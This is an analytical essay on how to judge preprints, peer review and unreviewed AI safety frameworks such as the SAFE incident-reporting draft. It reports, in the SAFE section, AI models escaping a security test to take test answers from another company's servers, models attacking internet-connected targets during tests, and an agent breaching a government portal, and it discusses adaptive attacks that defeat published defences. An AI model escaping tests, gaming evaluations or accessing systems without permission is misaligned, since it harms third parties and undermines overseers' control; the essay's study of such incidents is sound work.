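Clarissa Carneiro and colleagues looked at how fully biology papers report their methods, such as how the researchers assigned animals to groups. They used a checklist to score 56 bioRxiv preprints and the published versions of the same papers. The published versions reported 4.7 percentage points more of the checklist items, a real but small improvement.

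The early months of COVID-19 put more strain on authors and reviewers. Liam Brierley and colleagues compared the abstracts of more than 180 preprints from that period with their published versions. They found major changes to the conclusions in 17% of COVID-19 papers and 7% of the others. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, cite a less favorable result, that nearly half of the medRxiv preprints cited by leading medical journals differed from their final form in title, data or conclusions. A new title is much less serious than a new conclusion, so the combined figure overstates the problem. Results in this area are easy to describe as reassuring or worrying. Miura and Sakata cite the same COVID-19 comparison for "broadly similar expert evaluations" in their introduction and for "substantial discrepancies in results and interpretation"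 later.

If a preprint and its published version are similar, the preprint may have been good already, or the reviewers may have left problems unfixed. Comparing the texts can't show which. It also leaves out the preprints that no journal accepted, which were 23% of those in the medRxiv study and are the ones readers have most reason to worry about.

The results carry over to AI only in part. Clinical researchers often register a trial's main outcome before they start, so they have less room to change it later. AI researchers rarely do this, so they can try a dozen measures and report the best. Machine-learning conferences also give authors a week or so to answer reviewers, while a journal can ask for a new experiment and wait six months for it, so AI papers probably change less under review. Martin Klein and colleagues compared some 12,000 arXiv papers, mostly in physics and mathematics,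 with their published texts and found very little difference.

The timing of posting also complicates the comparison. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Else Does It*, interviewed 15 academics in AI and human-computer interaction, one of whom used to post papers only after a conference had accepted them. Such a preprint has already been through review, so it naturally resembles the published version. Yang, Tong and colleagues excluded papers that a journal had published within three months of posting, because these were probably near acceptance when they were posted.

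Comparisons of preprints with their reviewed versions are of very little use for safety frameworks, because few frameworks go through peer review and nobody has compared a set of them before and after it.

### Who comments on a preprint

Carneiro and another group of colleagues tested the claim, often made by supporters of preprints, that the whole field reviews them once they are public. Of the 52,736 preprints that bioRxiv and medRxiv posted in 2020, 7.3% had received at least one comment on the server after an average of seven and a half months. The typical comment was 43 words long, but most comments from people other than the authors contained a criticism, correction or suggestion.

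An unusual number of people were reading preprints in 2020. The count misses emails to authors, seminars and arguments on social media, so the true share of preprints that somebody criticised is higher. But a later reader can't find most of those criticisms, and arXiv, which hosts most AI preprints, has no comment section. A reader who finds no criticism of an AI preprint has therefore learned almost nothing.

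### Two committees, the same papers

Peer review at least guarantees that several people read a paper. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has twice tested how well reviewers judge papers by sending some submissions to two committees, neither of which knew the other's decision. Programme chairs Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the experiment in 2014, and their successors repeated it in 2021, when the conference was several times larger.

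| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement if both had picked at random | 35% | 35% |
| Accepted by one committee, rejected by the other | 57% of those accepted | 51% of those accepted |

The random figure comes from the acceptance rate. Each committee accepted roughly 22.5% of papers, so two committees choosing at random would disagree on 2 × 0.225 × 0.775 = 35% of them. The same kappa calculation that gave 0.42 for the AI judges of OpenAI's Model Spec gives about 0.26 for the 2014 committees and 0.34 for the 2021 committees. The committees did better than chance, but the other committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

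Years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for the 2014 papers with how often other researchers cited them. The scores had no correlation with citations for accepted papers and some correlation for rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at picking out the best.

A rejection is weak evidence against a paper, and an acceptance is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because authors can resubmit rejected papers and readers see only the acceptance. If the decisions are independent, a middling paper with a 25% chance at each conference has a 1 − 0.75³ = 58% chance of getting into at least one of three.

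The experiments were about choosing papers for a conference with limited space, where a sound but dull paper can lose to an exciting one. They did not test whether reviewers catch errors.

### Errors in accepted papers

In December 2025 Federico Bianchi and colleagues counted errors in accepted papers with a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5. It looked only for verifiable mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradicted the text. The checker reported an average of 3.8 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. If that rate holds for all the reported mistakes, about five per NeurIPS paper in 2025 were real.

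Most of the errors were small, and longer papers have more room for them, so the rise doesn't prove that reviewers got worse. Still, all of these papers had passed review, so a reader who takes a number from one should check it against the paper's own tables.

Papers can pass peer review with invented references, even though searching for a title takes only a minute. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI writing, reported about 100 invented citations in some 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted the year before. Either the reviewers didn't look up those sources, or nobody acted on what they found.

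Part of the reason is the volume of submissions. The AAAI conference received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the previous year's number, and tripled its review committee to 28,000 people, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). So at least two-thirds of that committee had not served the year before. Most reviewers everywhere are unpaid, and many are graduate students.

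### AI reviewers

Reviewers under this pressure turn to AI models. For 2026, ICML, another large machine-learning conference, let reviewers choose between a ban on such models and limited use of them. The organisers hid watermarks in the papers to catch reviewers who had accepted the ban but uploaded a paper to a chatbot anyway. According to argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a researcher's blog post about the affair, the organisers flagged about 800 reviews, checked each by hand, and rejected about 500 papers whose authors included an offending reviewer. They rejected these papers because of an author's conduct as a reviewer, which is one more reason not to read much into a rejection.

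AAAI instead added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The evidence on the quality of such reviews has changed quickly. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list two recent comparisons with opposite results. Human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

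King and Worthington's own October 2026 experiment used 124 papers by university researchers and 134 human reviews from a service that pays experts well. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, compared the reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample. The AI reviews were rated better on every criterion. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews. Because an AI judge might prefer AI prose, King and Worthington also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

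In *The Machine Starts*, the political scientist Musgrave accepted that the machines won on basically every measure in King and Worthington's paper but thought the paper overclaimed. He also ran it through Claude with their own prompt, and the resulting report was generally critical and recommended major revision. Anyone who trusts AI reviews as much as the paper recommends should take that report seriously too.

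The experiment tested how well a review advises an author, though King and Worthington say they didn't measure whether revisions made the papers better. Nobody was deciding whether to publish the papers. A publication decision gives authors a reason to please the reviewer, and AI reviewers seem easy to sway. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) used a program to rewrite the presentation of unpublished papers without changing any method, result or proof, and the scores from three AI reviewers rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. An author can now raise a score this way overnight. The models were smaller or older than the one King and Worthington used, and people are also swayed by good writing, so the size of the effect may not last.

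An author's statement that an AI reviewed the paper is nearly worthless, since the author may have revised the paper until the AI gave a favorable review. An AI review is more useful when a reader requests it with a specific question, such as whether the totals in the tables add up.

### The paper that MIT disowned

In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at MIT posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described 1,018 scientists at the laboratory of a large, unnamed American company, which had given them an AI tool for inventing materials. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the best nearly doubled their output while the weakest third gained little.

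The paper was unusually convincing. The company had supposedly given the tool to teams in random order, the design economists trust most. The figures were precise, and the finding that AI helps the best people most was interesting and plausible. Two of MIT's best-known economists, David Autor and Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize, praised the paper in the press. Newspapers reported the results, and the author submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field.

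In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew about materials research took questions about the paper to the two professors. The professors couldn't resolve them and told MIT, which carried out a confidential review. On 16 May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research. It didn't publish its findings, citing student privacy, but said the author was no longer at the university. It also asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and the journal to stop considering it.

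The case is an argument against preprints, since newspapers reported the results before any referee had finished reviewing them. But it is unclear whether referees would have stopped the paper. They would have been economists reading the same manuscript as everyone else, and a confidentiality agreement with an unnamed company is a normal reason not to share data. The person who raised the alarm knew a different field and could read the paper because it was public.

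The chain of trust failed because journalists relied on the professors, who relied on a student they knew and on data they had presumably not seen being collected. Each endorsement made the paper look better supported, but none added a check on the data.

### Guessing from the author's record

Readers without the time to check a preprint often look at who wrote it. Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *TopVenues*, measured how well this works in computer security. Of the 5,185 security preprints posted on arXiv in 2023, they found 330 in the proceedings of the field's four top conferences up to the end of 2025. They then asked how many of those 330 a reader could have picked in advance from the authors' earlier papers at the same conferences.

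| Which preprints the reader picks | Picked | Later at a top conference | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5,185 | 330 | 6.4% | 100% |
| Any author has an earlier top paper | 1,872 | 298 | 15.9% | 90.3% |
| The first author has one | 523 | 138 | 26.4% | 41.8% |

Precision is the share of picked papers that succeeded, here 138 of 523. Recall is the share of successful papers that the reader picked, here 138 of 330. A reader who trusted only experienced first authors would have been wrong about nearly three picks in four and would have missed 192 of the 330 successes.

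Barbieri and colleagues present this as a useful filter, and it is useful for deciding what to read. Picking by first author works four times better than picking at random. The filter is most informative when a preprint has no experienced authors. Only 32 of the 3,313 such preprints, about 1%, reached a top conference.

It is a poor way to decide what to believe, though. A correct preprint may go to a smaller conference or never be published, and the researchers couldn't count papers that were accepted after 2025 or whose titles had changed a lot. Acceptance can also depend partly on the author's name. Conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which over a third of reviewers at two top computer science conferences admitted searching online for the papers they were reviewing. Another study found that less confident reviewers gave higher scores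 to papers by well-known authors.

More elaborate predictions are only moderately accurate. Yang, Tong and colleagues trained a program on the text of heart-disease preprints, scores from an AI model and early download counts. When comparing a preprint that later reached a strong journal with one that stayed unpublished, the program ranked the published one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

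### How alignment researchers review each other

Research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, developed largely outside journals. Its main venue has been the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post arguments and comment on each other's work. Pablo (2022) dates its official launch to 29 October 2018 and quotes the founders, who wrote that in an earlier age they might have worked on a conference or journal instead.

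A good comment thread can be better than a referee's report, because the author has to answer in public and others can join in. But nobody assigns readers to a post. In its plans, the new Alignment Journal complained that informal review is very uneven, that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert scrutiny, and that academic employers give no credit for informal review. The journal stands to benefit from these criticisms, but the preprint comment figures suggest that it is right.

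The journal wants to fix this by paying reviewers, and it plans to offer roughly $500 to $2,000 a review. One suggested scale started at $100 plus $20 a page, doubled that amount for an excellent review, and then added $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $100 + $400 + $100 = $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early, would earn $1,200, plus $300 if the reviewer also wrote the public summary.

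That summary, the reviewer abstract, is the more original idea. Several experts read a conference paper, but readers often learn little more than that it was accepted. The journal plans to publish a few paragraphs by a reviewer beside each accepted paper, describing its strengths, its caveats and the readers it would suit. In a trial at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, reviewers made points that authors rarely put in their own abstracts. One described a result about random neural networks as a fairly straightforward but useful extension of what others had proved. Another warned that a paper's theorems rested on strong assumptions.

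Authors can withdraw a paper if they can't accept the summary, so the harshest summaries may never appear. The organisers expected quarrels during the trial but saw very few. They paid about $850 a paper. First reports came promptly, but follow-up replies were slow.

*The Alignment Journal* opened to all submissions in October 2026, as MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced there on the 22nd. Its homepage has since listed no published papers and four under review, with three of their nine reviewer places filled, so it is too early to know whether paying reviewers leads to better reviews. Charitable funds are covering the first year.

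Most documents that AI safety standards rely on would not qualify for review at Alignment Journal. Its scope centres on theory, and the editors say they are currently unlikely to review work on AI governance or security engineering. They will usually reject benchmark papers without review, as well as position essays that lack a strong technical contribution. A working group with a draft incident-reporting template would have to seek review elsewhere.

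Authors must also post a preprint before they submit, but arXiv's computer science section now accepts surveys only after another venue has reviewed them. The two rules conflict for one of the four papers under review, a survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. The journal allows exceptions for such cases.

The editors are well-known researchers, and at least four people on its boards work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Reviewers can see the authors' names, and in a field this small they will often know the authors. The advisory board can hear complaints against editors, which helps, but the early plans left the conflict-of-interest policy undecided.

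### Whether to cite a preprint

Journals already accept citations to unreviewed preprints, at least in biology and medicine. Miura and Sakata studied citations from long-established journals to about three million preprints on six servers, and identified the preprints that no journal had published within two years. In 2021, the peak year, nearly 19% of the journals' articles cited at least one of these.

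They also measured how willing authors are to cite preprints, by dividing preprints' share of references by their share of everything that could be cited. If preprints made up 10% of the available papers, authors with no preference would give them about 10% of their references, and the ratio would be 1. The actual ratio was between 0.05 and 0.1, so authors still strongly prefer journal articles. It rose steeply from the mid-2010s, stalled during the pandemic, and by 2022 had fallen to about half its 2021 level.

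Miura and Sakata read the long rise as evidence that preprints have become legitimate to cite in their own right. That fairly describes what authors do, but a citation can also be a criticism or a passing mention. Some of the "unpublished" preprints may have appeared in journals under a new title or a different first author, which the matching method would miss.

The best argument for citing preprints is that refusing would exclude work that is widely relied on. Grigori Perelman posted three papers in 2002 and 2003 that proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics, and never sent them to a journal. By 2025 they had more than 6,000 citations. Other mathematicians had spent years checking every step, which is more than most journals would have done. Waiting for review can also delay urgent findings. In Barbieri and colleagues' data, the top security papers that had a preprint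 appeared on arXiv a median of 154 days before the conference, which is a long time if the paper describes an attack on software that people are using.

However, a preprint can change or be discredited after somebody has relied on it. A policy report that cited the MIT paper in March 2025 still cites it today unless the report has been corrected. Later reports also tend to drop the preprint label. For example, "a preprint estimates" in one report becomes "research shows" in a second, which a third then cites.

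How much peer review adds to a preprint depends on why a report cites it. If the report cites it to show what the preprint proposes, such as the definition of a severity level, review would add almost nothing, because the text is the evidence. A proof or a piece of code is safe to cite once someone competent has checked it, whether or not a journal arranged the check. Measurements from private data are the riskiest to cite. Readers can't check them, and usually reviewers can't either, so acceptance by a journal should reassure people less than it does.

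Whoever cites a preprint should give the version and date, state that it is unreviewed, and look for a later version before publishing.

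## How to judge an unreviewed safety framework

Few safety frameworks ever reach a referee, so a reader who wants to rely on one has to do some of the referee's work. For a short document this takes an afternoon or so. A sensible order is:

1. Identify the claim.
2. Find the authors and their interests.
3. Check the version, the date and the record of changes.
4. Read the objections and the replies.
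5. Count how many requirements somebody could test.
6. Examine the evidence.
7. Look for independent use.
8. Decide how far to rely on the document.

The early steps take little time, and any of them can save work later. For instance, a reader who learns that a newer text has replaced this one can switch before spending hours on the old one's evidence.

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a good document to practise on. It is a draft scheme under which companies would report incidents involving AI agents. It has well-known backers and plenty of press coverage but no track record. It followed two disclosures of such incidents. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an internal security test and taken test answers from the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked targets during tests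 that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. The chip maker NVIDIA had launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July to share tools for securing AI systems. The alliance published SAFE on 4 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

### What SAFE's backers claim

The evidence a reader needs depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to borrow SAFE's list of records to keep after an incident needs only the draft, which contains the list. The Open Secure AI Alliance makes a much larger claim on its website, where *AI security has to be built in the open* describes SAFE as turning recurring failures into shared controls that reduce "systemic risk". A government that put off a law because SAFE exists would be relying on that claim, and would need evidence that companies report honestly and that their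 reports prevent accidents.

The rules are fairly concrete. As Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) explains, members would report any incident in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. They would also report certain near misses. A company would have to report an incident even if it thought its agent was attacking a simulation, because "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable".

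SAFE would study the reports for recurring failures and recommend controls. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) gives examples from the draft, such as blocking an agent's outgoing network traffic by default and stopping the agent automatically when it is unclear what it may access.

### Who wrote it

Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The five named companies know the subject but also have something to gain.

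Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security software, and a rule that makes companies keep detailed records of their agents would help them sell more of it. Hugging Face was the victim of the OpenAI incident. Red Hat sells open-source software. In a Red Hat post, its chief technology officer, Chris Wright, presents SAFE as part of an argument against restricting open models. NVIDIA's motive is partly political. Its head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, mentioned the new AI laws under discussion in Washington and said the company was trying to "get in front of this conversation" (Tech.eu, *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance*, 2026). A company can want fewer laws and still write a good reporting rule, but legislators should know about its motive before accepting the rule as a substitute for a law.

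These interests can also change after publication. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. If it does, one of the five companies will own another. The draft recommends that no single vendor control SAFE's findings, so its governance rules will need to count a parent company and its subsidiary as one vendor.

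The alliance moved from NVIDIA to the Linux Foundation on 2 September. As with the Model Context Protocol, the move gives it a neutral host but doesn't change who wrote the text.

Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members, although the agents that caused the July incidents belonged to two of them. When a reporter asked about OpenAI, Weatherford said the Linux Foundation was still vetting "hundreds and hundreds" of companies. He didn't say that OpenAI had applied, so this doesn't explain its absence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are instead planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the body would set benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments, and that they have asked the former White House adviser Sriram Krishnan to run it. A company that wants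 to report an incident in 2027 may have two industry bodies to choose from.

### Which text, and is it still a draft?

The alliance calls SAFE an RFC, or "request for comments", meaning only that the drafters want comments. Readers could easily mistake it for a finished standard because the IETF gives its published documents the same label. The name SAFE is also ambiguous, since people use it for the guidelines, the working group that would run the exchange, and the exchange itself. If a contract required a supplier to "comply with SAFE", a court would have to guess which one it meant.

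The draft is a text file on GitHub, which gives every change its own identifier. Anyone who quotes a deadline from the draft should therefore include the identifier of the version they used. Most press articles about SAFE date from August 2026 and describe the text as it stood then.

On 2 September the alliance's website still listed SAFE under "Current Request for Comments". The draft had no launch date, and companies had no way to file a report. Infosecurity Magazine's December article on the alliance covers new tools for testing models and doesn't mention SAFE. Until the alliance publishes an adopted text, a reader should treat SAFE as a proposal.

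The dates also help in judging the phrase "backed by more than 120 organisations". The alliance had roughly two dozen members when it launched and passed 120 eight days later, on the day it published the draft. So about a hundred of the backers joined in those eight days, and most of them can't have had much influence on the text.

### The objections and the replies

The drafters take comments as issues and proposed edits on GitHub, where a reader can see whether they answered an objection or closed it without answering. Critics of SAFE have also published elsewhere, and most object that a company reporting an incident creates evidence that others can use against it.

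SAFE is modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots have reported well over a million mistakes and near misses. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026) explains why pilots take part. Their reports go to NASA instead of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives fines for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. SAFE offers companies no such protection, since under the draft "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* points out that a lawyer suing a member could demand the records the member kept for SAFE.

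A week after publication, NVIDIA's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. NVIDIA helped write the draft, and companies that join an alliance are unlikely to object to sharing in general. They will face a harder decision when their lawyers read the first report.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who has filed a report with NASA as a pilot, raised another problem with SAFE. Pilots trust NASA's reporting system because NASA is a public body with no power to punish them, but in SAFE the participating companies would run the exchange and governments could only observe. Accascina also thought that companies might cite "safety" to hide embarrassing findings. The article proposed keeping reports confidential but making the lessons public, with narrow exceptions that expire.

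In a comment on the article, Justin Philip Flores asked what SAFE could offer a company in place of immunity. Accascina replied that it would at least offer a common system of record. That may be useful to the industry, but it doesn't give any one company a reason to report.

The comparison with aviation is also weak because, according to TinyFish, the FAA's protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Breaking into another company's servers is closer to an accident or a crime than to a near miss, and it is the main thing SAFE wants companies to report. So even if American lawmakers copied the aviation rules exactly, they would protect reports of near misses but not reports of the most serious incidents.

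The drafters could fix some of this themselves by having an independent body hold the reports and remove the names, but granting immunity would take a law. An earlier proposal, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), avoided this difficulty by focusing on promises that companies are free to make. It offered legal wording that AI developers could use to protect researchers who report flaws in good faith. A developer can waive its own right to sue a researcher, but not a victim's right to sue the developer.

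Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga expects SAFE to work only as a way of learning, because disclosure rules with tight deadlines lead companies to share as little as possible. In Mitiga's *SAFE Explained*, Parnes gives the US financial regulator's four-day rule as an example. But SAFE also has a deadline of four business days and requires a public report after 30 days, so the draft combines learning with the kind of disclosure rule Parnes criticizes. Parnes's colleague Brandon James Allen wants SAFE to cover more than harm to outsiders. An agent that deleted its own company's customer records would probably not trigger any of the three main reporting rules.

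SAFE also has outside supporters. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that the existing system for reporting software flaws doesn't suit agents, because there is often nothing to patch when an agent uses access it shouldn't have. Krell expected near misses to be the most valuable reports, since nobody publishes them now.

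### Counting what somebody could test

The next step is to go through the requirements and ask how an outsider would catch a member breaking each one. This is a rough version of the traceability file that the Model Context Protocol requires. Eight of SAFE's duties, which Axios and Cybersecurity Dive describe, come out like this:

| Duty | Could an outsider catch a breach? |
|---|---|
| Send SAFE a confidential report within four business days | Yes, if the start of the period is clear |
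| Give an update on repairs within 90 days | Yes, if the start of the period is clear |
| Preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and other evidence | Yes, by asking for the records |
| Tell customers within 72 hours of a "credible" exposure | Partly, since the member judges what is credible |
| Tell affected organisations as soon as possible | Hardly, because no date is clearly too late |
| Publish a preliminary report within 30 days, when appropriate | Hardly, because a member can always give a reason not to |
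| Report unauthorised access to other people's systems | Only if the victim or somebody else finds out |
| Report certain near misses | Almost never |

Three of the eight can be tested more or less as they stand, and one can be partly tested. The near misses that Krell values most are the hardest to check, so the scheme depends on companies wanting to report them. The duty to report them still has a point, since NASA can't check for unreported near misses either.

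The evidence rule is also weaker than it looks. It covers nine kinds of record, but a duty to preserve records doesn't by itself require a company to create them, so a company whose agents log almost nothing would have very little to preserve.

Testing a framework's rules on a real incident often exposes gaps that a careful reading misses. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing 50 petabytes of old data, and told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox.

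Suppose a SAFE member had done the same. If the four business days began with the breach, the member would have broken the rule before it knew about the breach. If they began when it identified the breach, it would have had to report by 4 September. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that the company contacts the victim once it is "confident" that it has found something. If the period began then, the member would effectively choose its own deadline. The starting point therefore matters more than whether the limit is four days or ten. Lehane also said that some governments want a thorough analysis first, while others want to hear immediately. A company that borrows SAFE's deadlines should specify when the period begins and whom to notify.

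### What evidence there is

Nobody has run SAFE, so the evidence for it is a comparison with aviation, which its backers stretch. Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system and compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. In aviation, these are separate systems. Pilots send NASA written accounts of what went wrong, while flight recorders go to accident investigators, who have the legal power to take them. SAFE would ask companies for something like flight recorder data without the investigators' powers or the protection pilots get when they report to NASA.

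Other frameworks include measurements, and a result of zero failures is the easiest to overinterpret. If a developer tests an agent 100 times and never sees it take an unsafe action, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

To see why, call the true failure rate p. If the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another, the probability of passing all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean run is the one at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

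(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit is 3% after 100 tests without a failure and 0.3% after 1,000. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, a run with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty.

The true failure rate may be far below the limit. But even a 0.3% failure rate would mean about 30 wrong payments a day for an agent that makes 10,000. To be 95% confident that the agent makes no more than one wrong payment a day on average, the developer would need about 30,000 tests with no failures. The rule applies only when there are no failures, and with one failure the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

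### When the rule gives false comfort

The calculation fails if the tests resemble one another. A developer might think of 20 ways to trick an agent, have a language model write 50 versions of each, and report 1,000 tests. If the wording makes no difference, the developer has run only 20 tests, and the limit is about 15% instead of 0.3%.

Usually the wording matters a little. Survey statisticians handle this by calculating how many independent tests the whole set is worth:

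effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of tests in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 for unrelated tests to 1 for identical ones. With m = 50 and r = 0.5, the 1,000 tests provide about as much information as 39 independent tests, and the limit is nearly 8%. Developers rarely report r, so a reader can replace n with the number of different ideas behind the tests. The resulting limit is cautious, but it covers only the kinds of attack the developer thought of.

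Adaptive attackers cause a worse problem because they look for the cases that fail, while the rule of three assumes that future cases will come from the same mix as the tests. If a defence fails 0.1% of the time, an attacker who guesses at random has a 95% chance of breaking it within 3,000 tries, which a program can make overnight. An attacker who learns from each refusal needs fewer tries and can reuse the attack that works.

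*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences for language models. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the defences. Their paper was a preprint too, but anyone who doubts such a result can rerun the attacks.

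### A preprint with numbers

*Agent Behavioral Contracts*, which Varun Pratap Bhardwaj posted on arXiv in February 2026, specifies a format for stating what an agent must and must not do. A contract has four parts: conditions that must hold before the agent starts, conditions that must hold throughout, rules on what it may do, and steps for recovering after it breaks a rule. Bhardwaj also wrote 200 test scenarios and AgentAssert, software that enforces the contracts.

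Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions with seven models from six companies. The contracts detected 5.2 to 6.8 minor violations per session that agents without contracts missed. This is more evidence than most frameworks have, but one person designed the rules, the software and the test.

The comparison between agents with and without contracts is much less impressive than it sounds, because an agent without a contract presumably has nothing that looks for violations and so would always detect none. The reported effect size, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, supports this reading. Researchers usually call 0.8 large, and Bhardwaj reports values from 6.7 to 33.8. A value of 33.8 nearly always means that one group could hardly have scored anything else. A better test would compare contracts with an ordinary alternative, such as writing the same rules in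 the agent's instructions, and count the harmful actions each prevents.

The agents kept to the strict rules between 88% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. At 88%, an agent breaks a strict rule about one time in eight, which is far too often for payments. If Bhardwaj divided the sessions evenly, each model had about 283, and by the rule of three a model with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.1%. If half of those sessions ran without contracts, the limit rises to about 2.1%. Both limits assume that the sessions were independent, but 1,980 sessions on 200 scenarios must include many repeats. They are also weak evidence of how an agent would do against an attacker who has read the contract and is looking for a gap in it.

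A developer could reasonably copy the four-part format and try it on one low-risk agent. The results don't justify telling a customer that agents with such contracts are safe.

### Has anyone else used it?

Independent use means that people who didn't write a framework have applied it and reported what happened. SAFE has had no independent use so far. Its many members show interest, and the working tools some have donated to the alliance are separate from the reporting scheme.

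People often use download counts as a substitute for review. When the Linux Foundation announced that it would host TRACE, an open specification for recording evidence of what AI software does while it runs, it reported nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks. Many of these could have come from automated systems, which often download a package again each time they test a program. A project that did so 200 times a day would produce 14,000 downloads in ten weeks, so ten such projects could account for the whole total. TRACE may well have many more users than that, but the download count doesn't show how many.

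A buyer would learn more from two named organisations that had tried a safety framework for six months and published what they changed or gave up on than from a download count, however high.

A company can gather a little of this evidence about SAFE on its own. Parnes suggests asking how much of the evidence on SAFE's list the company could produce if one of its agents had gone rogue yesterday. Mitiga sells software for collecting such records, so it benefits when companies find gaps, but the exercise takes a day of staff time and doesn't require joining anything. A team that can't find out which credentials the agent held has learned something useful, whatever happens to SAFE.

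### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

The largest AI developers publish frameworks describing how they will manage severe risks from their models. A typical framework names dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. It then lists the safeguards the company will add when a model reaches a threshold. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it.

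A company that writes its own framework usually also judges whether it has complied, and it can raise a threshold shortly before one of its models would reach it. Its record of changes therefore deserves more attention than a community project's. The useful comparison is between the version in force on the day a model was released and the version from a year earlier.

AI companies disagree about whether outsiders should be involved in safety. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Such access could help them judge a framework, because outsiders can read it but seldom see whether staff follow it.

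Two nonprofits published independent gradings in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute graded companies on their safety work as a whole. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, scored the text of the frameworks.

| | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 8 | 12 |
| Criteria | 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance | 65 criteria in four areas: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk |
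| Who scored | A panel of eight experts | SaferAI's own researchers |
| Results | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D for xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek, D− for Alibaba Cloud | From 8% to 35% |
| Reviewed before publication? | No, apart from the panel's own grading | No, posted as a preprint |

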